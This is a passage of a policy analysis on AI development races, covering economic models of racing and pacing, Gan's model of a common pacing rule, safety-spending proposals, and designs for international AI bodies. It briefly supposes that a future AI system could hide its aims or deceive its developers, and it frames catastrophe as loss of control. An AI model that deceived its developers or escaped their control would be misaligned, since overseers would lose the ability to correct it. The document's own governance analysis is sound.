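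With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh consider a hazard of 0.9, where both firms would be better off pacing. Suppose a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival then paces too, both are safe from then on. If the rival races instead, the leader ends up with 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced straight away. This 1.5 per cent loss is enough to keep both firms racing.

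In this middle range, the firms need only a reason to believe each other, which an agreement with good monitoring might supply without a merger. The case for a single body is stronger in the low range, where no voluntary agreement holds. The firms judge the danger to be low by counting only their own lost profits, so a risk that is small next to a company's growth could still be far too large for everybody else. Fudenberg and Koh observe that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took some of society's losses into account.

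*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that the risk of even an enormous catastrophe deters nobody. In its model, a catastrophe hurts every developer whoever causes it, so a developer faces the same risk whether it goes now or later. Fudenberg and Koh also assume a shared catastrophe, but in their model the leader's restraint can reduce the danger, and a greater hazard makes pacing easier. The models disagree about whether one developer's delay makes the world safer or merely lets a rival reach the same dangerous point first. Delay can plausibly help when two developers are far ahead of everyone else, but the bleaker model seems more accurate when ten are close together.

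In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety knowledge advances at the same speed whatever the firms spend, so their result concerns time rather than the share of resources that goes to safety. But that speed affects whether restraint can last. If the danger is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, raising the speed, *g*, from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the two boundaries from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. Firms give up less growth by pacing, so a smaller danger is enough to keep them pacing. This suggests that public funding for safety research could help calm a race without a merger, as well as make the resulting systems safer.

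### What developers know about each other

In the table for Armstrong's model, the risk rises or stays the same with each step from teams knowing nothing about abilities to knowing every team's ability. When they know every team's ability, the leader can take precautions only up to its lead divided by the enmity. At full enmity, a team that is 0.3 ahead takes precautions of only 0.3. If it took more, the team behind could gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. Close races are therefore the dangerous ones, and teams gamble because they know the race is close. By this argument, Anthropic might do harm by publishing measurements of its own progress.

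In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) trace the result to Armstrong's extreme assumption that the team with even a slightly higher score always wins. If luck also matters, a small lead only slightly improves a team's chance of winning, so cutting corners helps less. Public knowledge is then often safer than private knowledge, because developers who learn that they are far apart compete less hard. Emery and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Losers tend to be weaker teams that have cut more corners, so the race becomes more dangerous the more their systems can contribute to a disaster.

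Fudenberg and Koh give a different reason for openness. A company's internal model can be more capable than the one it sells. If a rival finds out only after a delay, the company can build a lead before anybody responds. When the hazard is in the middle range and the maximum danger is low enough, pacing lasts only if this delay is short.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Information about rivals is dangerous if developers can use it only to decide how hard to compete, but useful if they can also use it to check that the others have slowed down. Checking on rivals seems at least as realistic a use for companies that watch each other continuously, particularly once they have agreed on a pace.

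### Where competition rewards safety

Markets often make products safer. An airline whose planes crash loses passengers, and a company whose AI leaks customers' data will lose those customers to a competitor. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* accepts that, for many types of AI accident, fierce competition should lead firms to invest considerably in safety. Choi and colleagues' model allows for the same effect, since the larger market share that an early firm keeps can be understood partly as a reward for a product that has proved safe.

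Competition encourages safety when customers can see the danger and would suffer from it themselves, but neither condition holds for the worst risks. A hospital that buys an AI system can tell whether it makes mistakes in patients' records, but it can't judge whether the next model would deceive its developers, and a catastrophe would harm people who never bought anything. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* therefore concludes that companies neglect forward-looking research on catastrophic risks, and cites a growing number of stories about leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. These stories are suggestive, but they don't establish that the firms would have tested more carefully without rivals.

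In a more hopeful version, companies compete to be the safest developer, for the sake of their reputation with staff, governments and cautious customers. Bueno de Mesquita's result on commitment gives this some theoretical support, because it means one firm's credible caution can make its rivals more cautious. The practical evidence is thin. After Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development in September 2026, the heads of several other American AI firms voiced support, as Fudenberg and Koh record, but doing so required little of them. Competing on safety also requires a way to compare companies, and so far the only figure available is Anthropic's 6 per cent for computing power.

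The remaining objection is that safety and capability do not compete for resources. A model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and more useful, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes how hard it is to separate investment in safety from investment in product quality. Armstrong's model can show how much this might matter. If the five hostile teams know nobody's ability, and half the time they spend on precautions also counts towards performance, each team gives up only half as much speed for the same level of *s*. Each then raises its precautions from 0.4 to 0.8, and the risk falls from 60 to 20 per cent.

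That large effect is a good reason to distrust any general claim that competition must leave safety research underfunded. But it relies on treating precautions as one thing, half of which pays for itself. A real company can fund the safety work that improves its products, such as making a model follow instructions, and put off the work that doesn't, such as a year-long study of whether a future system could hide its aims. Race pressure would then change the kind of safety research that companies do more than the amount. The share of its resources that a company spends on safety could stay level, or even rise, while research on catastrophic risks shrank. Checking this would require sorting safety projects by whether the company would have funded them anyway, and no AI company has published accounts in that form.

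## What a single decision-maker would change in a worked model

Premise 2 is that a single body would remove the pressure to race. The models in the previous section explain why rivals hurry but don't estimate how much longer development would take if one decision-maker set the pace. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates this in the November 2026 preprint that divides computing power into the shares *i*, *x* and *s*. The preprint compares three racing companies with the same three companies under a *common rule*, which sets the same research share for all of them. The rule stands in for a single decision-maker because whoever sets it weighs the gains and losses of all three companies together.

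### The parts of the model

Gan models a *takeoff period*, which begins when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company's computing power doubles every six months, however it uses its chips. Quadrupling the chips used for capability research only doubles the pace of that research, but the research becomes ten times as productive over the period because AI takes on more of it. Progress therefore starts slowly. At full speed, a company completes the takeoff period in 18 months but takes about 15 months to get halfway.

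A catastrophe here means losing control of AI or a failure of similar size. The risk comes from using a powerful system, which adds some risk every month, and from training a more powerful one, which adds risk with each step up in capability. Gan adds these risks together into a *cumulative hazard*, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). A hazard of 1.39, for example, gives a probability of 75 per cent.

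Safety research reduces both kinds of danger. A company that uses 5 per cent of its computing power for safety research gains 0.086 units of safety knowledge a month, and each unit divides the remaining danger by about 2.7. A year of this work adds 1.03 units, which reduces the danger at every later level of capability to 36 per cent of what it would otherwise be.

Delay lets a company reach each level knowing more about safety, but it also keeps the company at each level longer, exposed to whatever danger remains. When companies use half their chips for capability research, a month of delay removes 10.8 per cent of hazard through extra knowledge and adds 2.6 per cent through longer exposure. The net benefit is 8.3 per cent after rounding, so *H* falls by 0.083. Gan calls this the *value of a month*, *V*. It shrinks as companies slow down, so each further month of delay helps less.

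### The hurdle for one more month of delay

A company slows down only if the value of a month covers what it loses by waiting. To find that threshold, suppose *N* equal companies each discount the future at a rate *r* per month. One of them will win a commercial prize, and every company also has a business that survives if there is no catastrophe. The prize makes up a fraction *π* of everything at stake. Each month of lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by e^*κ*, so *κ* measures how much a head start helps.

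Now suppose one company considers arriving a month sooner.

1. Its own project carries one *N*th of the industry's danger, so the total hazard rises by *V*/*N*.
2. It receives its payoff a month earlier, which is worth *r*.
3. Its chance of winning the prize rises from 1/*N* by about *κ*(*N* − 1)/*N*². As a fraction of everything the company expects to earn, that increase is worth *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*.
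4. It stops speeding up when the cost equals the gain, *V*/*N* = *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*.

Multiplying both sides by *N* gives the hurdle:

*V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Gan sets *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25 per cent, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5. These values make the first term 0.75 per cent and the second 7.5 per cent, so a racing company accepts another month of delay only if that month cuts the hazard by at least 8.3 per cent.

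With a single decision-maker, *N* = 1. The second term disappears because there is no rival to take the prize from, and the first falls to *r*. The hurdle is then 0.25 per cent, one thirty-third of its former value. Gan also derives this figure directly for the common rule. Somebody wins the prize at any common speed, so the prize gives the rule-setter no reason to hurry. The rule-setter also counts all of the danger instead of a third of it.

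The racing hurdle therefore has three parts. Ordinary impatience accounts for 0.25 points, which a single decision-maker would keep. Another 0.5 points arise because each company ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates, and the remaining 7.5 points come from race pressure.

The fall to exactly *r* depends on spreading a fixed amount of danger across however many projects exist. If each project instead carries its own fixed danger, closing two of the three immediately removes two-thirds of the total danger. The remaining developer then has a hurdle of 3*r*, or 0.75 per cent, and works somewhat faster than the common rule allows. Even so, with only one project running, the risk of catastrophe is about 4 per cent by Gan's equations, slightly less than under the common rule.

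### From 18 months to 69

The table gives Gan's results, with every company's safety share fixed at 5 per cent.

| Arrangement | Hurdle (per month) | Research share | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four racing companies | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing companies | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing companies | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
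| Three companies, no reward for arriving first | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | – | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A research share of 0.06 per cent is nearly a complete halt at first. But after 69 months of doubling, each company has about 2,900 times its original computing power. By then, 0.06 per cent of the total is more than three times as many chips as a racing company used for capability research at the start.

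Under the common rule, capability research falls from 50 per cent of the chips to almost nothing. Safety research stays at 5 per cent, and the freed chips go to serving customers, which rises from 45 to nearly 95 per cent. In this model, all of the reduction in risk comes from taking more time. This supports premise 2, because a decision-maker without rivals does choose to go much more slowly, but it is not evidence for premise 4, that managers would spend the freed resources on safety.

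The share of the risk reduction that comes from ending the race depends on the order of the changes. Ending the reward for arriving first achieves 63 of the 69 percentage points, or 91 per cent, if it is the first change. If each company first had to count all the danger from its own research, risk would fall from 75 to 33 per cent while the companies were still competing, and ending the competition would then account for only 39 per cent of the total reduction. The average share across the two orders is 65 per cent. The two causes multiply each other, because a company that ignores two-thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight to every private gain from speed. A single body would remove both causes at once, so the order matters mainly for policies that address one of them, such as liability for damage or a promise to share profits.

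Gan repeats the comparison with a 25 per cent risk of catastrophe at full speed. The racing hurdle is then only 1.7 per cent a month. Under the common rule, the research share is 0.72 per cent and the risk falls from 25 to 3.8 per cent. This reduction is still large, at 21 points instead of 69, but ending the race for the prize explains less than half of it on average.

Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median estimates of the risk of 5 to 10 per cent, though they don't assume a takeoff at full speed. At a full-speed risk of 5 per cent, a month of delay is worth 0.31 per cent, barely above *r*. At about 4 per cent, a single decision-maker would have no reason to reduce the research share below the racers' 50 per cent. A merger would therefore not settle how much to slow down, because that depends on how dangerous the body's managers believe AI to be.

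### Spending more or slowing down

Racing companies with a safety share of 5 per cent gain 0.086 × 18 = 1.55 units of safety knowledge by the end of the takeoff period. Under the common rule, the same share yields 0.086 × 69 = 5.93 units. The additional knowledge makes the most capable systems about 80 times less dangerous. The overall risk falls by much less, partly because the slower companies spend years using systems at the early levels, before most of the knowledge exists.

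Using a larger share of chips for safety cannot match this within 18 months. Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated chips and that the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of chips. Raising that share from 5 to 25 per cent makes learning 0.5 + 0.5√5 = 1.62 times as fast. Even a company that used every chip for safety would learn only 2.74 times as fast as at 5 per cent, and would have about 4.2 units after 18 months.

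Racing companies also respond to a higher safety share by speeding up. With more knowledge, delay removes less danger, so the value of a month's delay falls below the hurdle. When Gan raises every company's safety share to 25 per cent, the companies put the other 75 per cent of their chips into capability research. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, they finish in just under 16 months with 2.2 units of knowledge, and the risk falls only from 75 to 53.6 per cent.

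If the companies had kept their research share at 50 per cent, the risk under Gan's equations would still be about 46 per cent. The faster race therefore adds only about 8 percentage points, and most of the remaining risk exists because 18 months is too short.

Spending and delay work best together. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed a law requiring each company to use at least 70 per cent of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for capability research. The table shows the risk of catastrophe in Gan's model at each level of spending. Gan reports every figure except the 12 per cent, which comes from putting the proposed minimums into the same equations.

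| | Safety share 5% | Safety share 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Three racing companies | 75% | 54% |
| Research share capped at 5% | 40% | 12% |
| Common rule at its preferred speed | 6% | 4% |

The cap gives the companies about 33 months, and the extra safety spending achieves more because it continues longer. Some safety research will also advance capability, and the AI Futures Project assumes that this adds the equivalent of another 5 per cent research share. With that addition, the risk rises from 12 per cent to about 19 per cent, still far below the 54 per cent for companies that spend just as much on safety but race.

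To deal with the overlap between safety and capability research, the proposal would have companies publish, by default, the code and results of everything they ran on the safety chips. A company that secretly used those chips to improve its models would pay for the work and then have to share it with its competitors. The group would begin with a minimum of 5 per cent, low enough to do little harm if companies spent all of it on capability, and raise it once the rules worked.

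American companies have so far agreed to something closer to the top row of the table. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord has no penalties and names no agency to supervise it, according to the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*.

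At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Neither the accord nor these deadlines limit the speed of AI development. Gan therefore expects no slowdown, since each company still gains as much as before by getting ahead. If the audits made safety research more productive, faster racing would cancel between a quarter and a third of the benefit.

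Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the companies can still define their own oversight, so even an increase in safety effort is uncertain. Gan's estimate for a 25 per cent safety share is therefore generous to the accord, which sets no minimum share.

### Where the numbers come from

The main inputs to Gan's scenario come from the AI Futures Project: three companies, an 18-month takeoff, and a 75 per cent risk at full speed. The group offered these figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. It also guessed that the risk would fall to about 40 per cent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, with the United States staying ahead of China throughout.

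That last guess matters most for the comparison between spending and delay. Gan sets the productivity of safety research by assuming that the assessors and the cap would have the same effect as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period. The figure of 0.086 units a month comes from this assumption, not from any study of how fast safety research advances. If safety researchers learned nothing, delay would only prolong the exposure to danger, and even a single decision-maker would go at full speed.

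Gan chose the value of *κ*, the advantage of a head start, so that the racing companies would settle on a research share of 50 per cent. The model can therefore show what a common rule would change if three companies raced at that speed, but it is not evidence that they would. No value of *κ* produces the 50 per cent share for takeoffs shorter than about 13 months. If the takeoff would last 36 months at full speed, the common rule lengthens it to 84 months and leaves a risk of 4 per cent, so the main result does not depend on the figure of 18 months.

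The assumption that computing power keeps doubling for 69 months is hard to believe, because investors would have to pay for 2,900 times as many chips while products hardly improved for the first few years. On the other hand, Gan may understate what slower companies would learn. Safety learning in the model depends on the share of chips, not their number, so researchers learn no more in a month from 5 per cent of a vast stock than from 5 per cent of a small one.

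Gan also fixes the safety share instead of letting companies choose it. The companies' payoff in the model counts only what they own at the end of the takeoff period, so they gain nothing from using chips to serve customers before then. If companies could choose, they would move all those chips to safety research, even in the middle of a race. This result is the opposite of premise 1, but it follows from leaving out revenue, so it is weak evidence about real companies. The model cannot show whether competition shrinks the safety share or whether a single body would raise it.

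The preprint has one author and no record of peer review. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the draft, and takes responsibility for the results. The direction of the main finding is much more secure than its size. The formula for the hurdle, which a reader can check by hand, implies slower development under one decision-maker whenever the value of a month rises with the research share. The figures of 69 months and 6 per cent depend on the whole scenario.

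### A common rule and an international body

Companies can follow a common rule without merging. The three companies in Gan's model keep their own chips and staff, and a government could impose the rule by law. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends an international version called Plan A. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, each country would regulate its own companies and verify what other countries were doing, without a single global regulator.

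Companies would find it harder to agree on a pace by themselves. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over alleged coordination to "pace" AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

Other measures could slow the race without a merger. If every company published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and Gan finds that companies would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, companies would keep some findings private, and rivals abroad could read the rest. Shrinking the prize, as the windfall clause in the previous section would, also helps. If the prize were a quarter of what is at stake instead of half, racing companies would use 8.4 per cent of their chips for capability research and the risk would be 49 per cent.

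A single international body with outside rivals would achieve much less than a common rule that binds everyone. If the body took over one of the three companies and alone adopted the common rule's research share, the other two would slow only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk would be 57 per cent. If it instead absorbed two companies and raced the third on equal terms, Gan's result for two competitors suggests a risk of about 53 per cent.

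Even a rival that starts well behind would limit how long the body could go slowly. *Agreements Have a Clock* considers a foreign competitor six months behind the leader, which at first owes 81 per cent of its progress to ideas that spread from the leader. When the leader stops, the competitor gradually loses that source of progress but still catches up in 12 months. A body that kept to a research share of 0.06 per cent would progress so slowly at first that the competitor would overtake it after a little over a year, with more than four years of the body's 69-month plan left.

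Slowing down at the wrong time could make the world less safe. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, two of the domestic rules reduce the leader's own risk of causing a catastrophe but raise the global risk if the foreign competitor keeps racing. One sets a monthly limit on risk, and the other allows companies to use only older models for AI research. Both cause most of their delay late in the takeoff period, when the competitor can catch up at dangerously high capability.

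Exclusivity would solve this problem if the member states could enforce it for long enough. In the same paper's example, two countries agree to pause and monitor each other for secret advances. Their computing power keeps growing during the pause, so cheating becomes quicker and the monitoring needed to deter it becomes more expensive. Both countries can gain from the agreement only until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, which is less than half the length of the common rule's takeoff period. A body that two great powers joined voluntarily might face the same difficulty, although governments with staff inside a shared organisation could probably monitor each other more cheaply than governments running separate national programmes.

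Merging the companies would also pool their chips, which the common rule does not do. If a body combined the computing power of all three and kept the research share at 50 per cent, Gan's equations imply that it would finish in about 12 and a half months instead of 18. It would have to cut that share substantially just to avoid going faster than the race it replaced.

Whether they did so would depend on how impatient their governments were. For a single decision-maker the hurdle is *r*, which Gan sets at 0.25 per cent a month, or about 3 per cent a year, an ordinary rate for an investor. A government that hoped to announce new medicines before an election might act as if *r* were 2.75 per cent a month. The body would then choose a research share of 3.1 per cent, finish in about 37 months and run a 33 per cent risk of catastrophe, even with no rival. Governments that also counted the public's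 losses, which Gan's rule-setter ignores, might go more slowly.

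## The international bodies proposed

The common rule in Gan's model slows development so much because it binds every developer at once. Most proposals for an international body include no such rule, and they differ on who would join and what the body would do. The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the name "CERN for AI". Some are public alternatives to the commercial developers, or joint projects to build the most advanced systems. Others would test companies' models for safety, or secure more computing power for Europe. A testing institute does no capability research, so it could not shift resources from that work to safety.

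The table compares four designs for a body that would develop advanced AI itself. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis propose a consortium called MAGIC, and MacAskill proposes Intelsat for AGI. The other two designs are both called "CERN for AI". One is Brundage's, and the other comes from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) sets out how such an institution might run.

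| | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI | Brundage's plan | CFG's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Any country that signs | Nine founding countries; others can buy in | A few companies and countries, later all countries | EU and neighbouring countries, plus partners such as the UK and Canada |
| Exclusive? | Yes, worldwide | Yes among members; trade penalties for others | Not at first | No |
| Who pays | Member states; no sum given | Shareholders; no sum given | Companies and governments; no sum given | EU, members and companies; €30–35 billion over three years |
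| Who votes | No rule given | Countries, by equity; the US has 52% | Left open | A board of member countries |
| Safety resources | Core mandate; no share given | A scaling policy; no share given | Safety work before capability work; no share given | One of four research areas; the summary gives no separate sum |

The CFG's budget figure covers the whole institution. The other three designs don't specify a total budget or the share of money, computing power or staff that would go to safety. They rely on a mission, a condition for proceeding or a set order of work, each of which would affect safety spending differently.

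### MAGIC

Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might lead the consortium, with all members sharing the benefits. The proposal doesn't specify how members would divide the costs or votes, and Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether its moratorium on all other advanced AI development is politically feasible.

The consortium would start with models about as capable as the best existing ones (GPT-4 in 2023) and look for provably safe designs that could do the same things. It would slowly make any such designs more capable, but if it found none, it would stop building and wait for new evidence. This is a very strict requirement, since nobody has yet proved that any large AI model is safe.

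Such a gate could raise the safety share even without an earmark, because the consortium's researchers could not move on to more capable general systems until they passed it. But they could still work on narrow AI systems for science, which Hausenloy and colleagues expect to produce the consortium's first results, perhaps including a cure for cancer. Member governments might well prefer that work to a long search for a proof of safety, and the two would compete for the same chips.

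The consortium could also hold back safety research elsewhere. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one central facility. They suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as a compromise, and a "compute bank" from which outside researchers could borrow computing power. Yet the consortium's scientists would work in separate compartments, and their contracts would forbid them to join similar projects after leaving, so much of what they learned about safety could stay inside the consortium.

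*Taking control* calls the same consortium "the world's unified AGI safety project", which would hire researchers from around the world to work on controlling powerful systems. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, would divide MAGIC's tasks between two organisations. One would carry out all the most advanced training runs in a single facility. The other would monitor computing power and supervise the release of the facility's models.

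### Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill models his structure on Intelsat, the organisation through which governments jointly ran communications satellites. The founders of the AI version would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries important to the supply of chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). China could join later, but MacAskill excludes it from the founders because he presumes that the United States would refuse to include it.

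Members would buy equity and receive a share of the profits. Under the draft treaty that Forethought published with the plan, the United States would hold 52 per cent and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries "in good standing", which mainly means those that don't train advanced models without permission. The rest would be sold in stages, including to companies, though only countries could vote. Major decisions, such as which company to hire and when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes, and a simple majority would decide everything else. The research budget is not listed as a major decision, so the United States could probably set it alone.

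The body would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI, and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. MacAskill wants the body to be far enough ahead that it could slow down at crucial points. He accepts that the larger runs would bring AGI sooner, but thinks that more control over its development would justify this.

This plan could easily shrink the safety share. Suppose a company spends 94 units of computing power on capability research and 6 on safety research, which matches Anthropic's figure for one week in July. If the body tripled capability research and left safety research unchanged, the safety share would fall to about 2 per cent. If it multiplied capability research by ten, the share would fall to 0.6 per cent. To keep the share at 6 per cent, the body would have to allocate 18 units to safety research in the first case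 and 60 in the second.

The draft treaty instead requires a responsible scaling policy, which is a plan that sets safety conditions that must be met before each increase in capability. The policy would need two-thirds of the votes to pass, and its effect on resources would depend on how strict the members made it.

They would have some reason to make it lenient. MacAskill writes that on current trends the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, so a run ten times larger would cost $10 trillion. Governments and companies that had bought equity on that scale would want profits soon, even if the body had no rivals. MacAskill calls the note work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong, but any plan that pays investors from AI sales would have this problem.

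### Brundage's sequence

Brundage would start with the companies and countries that were willing. One company might commit 1 per cent of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its contribution to 3 per cent. Companies could also make promises that took effect only once enough others had signed. He doesn't settle who would vote on what, though he suggests people chosen at random might make some of the decisions, since they would have no company or country to favour.

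The work would follow a rough order, with some overlap:

1. Build secure chips and data centres, so that nobody can steal the models.
2. Pool safety research, and agree on the conditions for making AI more capable.
3. Pool computing power, engineers and secret methods to build AI far beyond human ability.
4. Distribute the benefits, partly through weaker versions of the AI.

Brundage's proposal describes pooled safety research in more detail than the others do. Experts from each company would try to break the other companies' models, which rarely happens now before a model is on sale. The partners would run large numbers of AI systems as safety researchers, under human supervision. Outside scientists would get secure access to study the inner workings of the most advanced models. They now mostly have to use published models that are somewhat less advanced.

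In the third stage, however, the safety share would probably fall by design. Brundage expects AI progress to speed up then, partly because computing power used for automated safety research could begin to move to capability research. If the body's total computing power stayed constant and it gave safety 40 per cent for two years of the second stage and 10 per cent for two years of the third, the average would be 25 per cent, but the share would be lowest when the systems became most dangerous.

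A good reason to do safety research early is that later work can build on it. But studying today's model may not reveal how a much more capable one would behave, and researchers can't study the new one until it exists. Brundage partly addresses this problem by requiring tests at set milestones during the third stage. A body that took the milestones seriously would need to keep plenty of computing power and staff in reserve to respond to what the tests found.

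If safety research fell behind, Brundage would have the body slow down. He says its data centres could run beneficial applications in the meantime. Under Gan's common rule, nearly all of the freed chips would similarly go to customers. Preparedness research might get even less from the body's budget, since Brundage lists investment in societal resilience among the policies to pursue outside the collaboration. He suggests, though, that the AI the body builds could later help with that work.

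### The European plan

In 2024, the CFG's *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, estimated that competitive computing infrastructure would cost €30–35 billion over three years. By Josh You's estimate, Anthropic alone now spends about that much in ten or eleven months. A budget meant to put the international body among the leading developers in 2024 would now fall far short.

Petropoulos and colleagues would set up the institution under EU law as a joint undertaking, a form of public-private partnership. A board of member countries would have ultimate control. Two boards of independent experts would advise it in public, one on whether the research served the mission and the other on decisions to scale up and release models. Besides contributions from governments and companies, the institution would earn money from licences and from renting out computing power. It could therefore rent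 out spare chips instead of using them for safety research.

The institution's four research areas are fundamental work on interpretability and reliability, scaling up promising methods, applications for social problems, and hardware. Only the first is clearly safety research. The applications could include some preparedness work, since the CFG mentions cybersecurity as one use of the institution's AI. Programme directors would have wide freedom to choose projects, on the model of ARPA, the American defence agency that funds risky research. The share of resources going to safety would therefore depend heavily on which directors the institution appointed.

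Juijn and colleagues argue that Europe can't rely on profit-driven foreign companies, or on regulation alone, to make AI safe. But the institution they propose is also meant to make Europe's economy more competitive and reduce its dependence on American technology. It would add one more developer to the race, and because it would be meant to catch up with the leaders, it might not be as cautious as the public developer that calms the race in Bueno de Mesquita's model.

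Some proposals avoid this problem by leaving out capability research. In 2023, a group of governance researchers outlined an "AI Safety Project" that would give leading safety researchers a large amount of computing power and access to companies' models. The law professor Kevin Frazier likewise argues that an international research body has the best chance of detecting the risks of AI. Such a body would increase safety research if governments paid for it with new money. It would not end the race, so it would not free the resources spent on it, and it might hire safety researchers away from the companies whose models most need safety work.

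### What an outside rival does to the plan

Brundage acknowledges that the collaboration he proposes could slow down only so far and for so long, because of companies and countries outside it. Gan's figures suggest that this limit is severe, since most of the risk of catastrophe would remain if a body slowed down alone.

The lead MacAskill hopes for would help for a while. If a rival's computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, it needs about nine and a half months to match the present size of a body with three times as many chips, and about 20 months to match one with ten times as many. MacAskill thinks that pausing for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable, and either lead would cover one such pause, though not the 69 months of Gan's common rule. The calculation also assumes that capability depends only on chips, but a rival that stole the body's methods could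 catch up sooner.

Brundage points out that the body might suspect a secret project abroad even if none exists. If nobody could rule it out, the suspicion could hurry members nearly as much as a real competitor would. A member with a secret project of its own might also vote to slow the body down, to gain time for that project. Exclusivity therefore reduces race pressure only to the extent that members believe everyone is obeying the rule.

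### What it would take to enforce exclusivity

Enforcement would start with a limit on the size of training runs. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested 10²⁴ calculations in 2023. Training GPT-4 took about 10²⁵, according to Juijn and colleagues, so the consortium's members would have banned other developers from runs even a fifth as large. MacAskill's draft treaty sets the limit at 10²⁷, a thousand times higher. Members could exceed it only with the body's permission, and only if inspectors verified that the new model could do little to automate AI research.

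To enforce the limit, Hausenloy and colleagues would require cloud companies to refuse any training run above it. They consider this easy because cloud companies already track large jobs, but it would not stop a developer with its own data centre. Governments would also need export controls on advanced chips, their designs and the machines that make them, and a register of the chips, which could change hands untracked in 2023. Finally, the member states would have to verify each other's enforcement, which might mean letting foreign inspectors into data centres.

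The number of organisations to monitor was manageable when Hausenloy and colleagues wrote. They cite an estimate by Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing power, that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips for the most advanced training. They expected the number to grow as chips became cheaper and more powerful.

A fixed limit also weakens as developers learn to do more with the same computing power, so both designs allow it to change. If the computing power needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds every year, the limit would have to fall about 550-fold over the 69 months of Gan's common rule to keep the same capability out of reach. MacAskill's limit of 10²⁷ would fall to roughly 2 × 10²⁴, a fifth of what GPT-4 needed. By then, inspectors would be looking for training runs that thousands of organisations might be able to afford.

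Countries that refused to sign would be harder to deal with than hidden data centres. The Future of Life Institute would let only countries with verifiable commitments import large numbers of chips. MacAskill would offer non-members cheap access to the body's AI, a promise not to use AI against their sovereignty, and some free equity. He would cut countries that broke the rules out of all AI-related trade. The free equity, 10 per cent of the total, is a weak incentive for a large power. Half of it would be split equally among countries and half by population, so China would receive less than 1 per cent of the total.

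The threat to withhold chips is stronger, at least for now. Brundage notes that a single Dutch company, ASML, makes a machine essential for producing the most advanced chips. He also thinks China could have its own competitive supply chain within several years, though he calls this speculative. If he is right, a body that hoped to impose exclusivity on China would have to do so soon, and one that began later would need China as a member.

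### What Europe has funded

The European Union has come closest to acting on the idea. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called for an AI research council modelled on CERN. In February 2025 she announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including a €20 billion fund for very large data centres known as gigafactories. The initial funding was to come from existing EU programmes, according to Mobile World Live's *EC bets big on AI with €200B investment plan*.

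The Commission invited bids for up to seven gigafactories in July 2026. The headline figure was €30 billion, but Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, reported that only about €1 billion was committed. The terms in ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* probably explain the gap. In the first phase, the EU can give four projects up to €100 million each and three projects up to €200 million each, for a total of up to €1 billion. A second phase could add €4 billion. Member states must match both phases, which would bring public funding to €10 billion and leave private investors to supply the rest of the €30 billion.

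Bidding closed on 12 November, and the Commission expects to choose the winners by early 2027. The €30 billion is about what the CFG wanted for its institution. But the gigafactories will rent computing power to companies, universities and public authorities, and no single management will decide how much of it goes to safety research.

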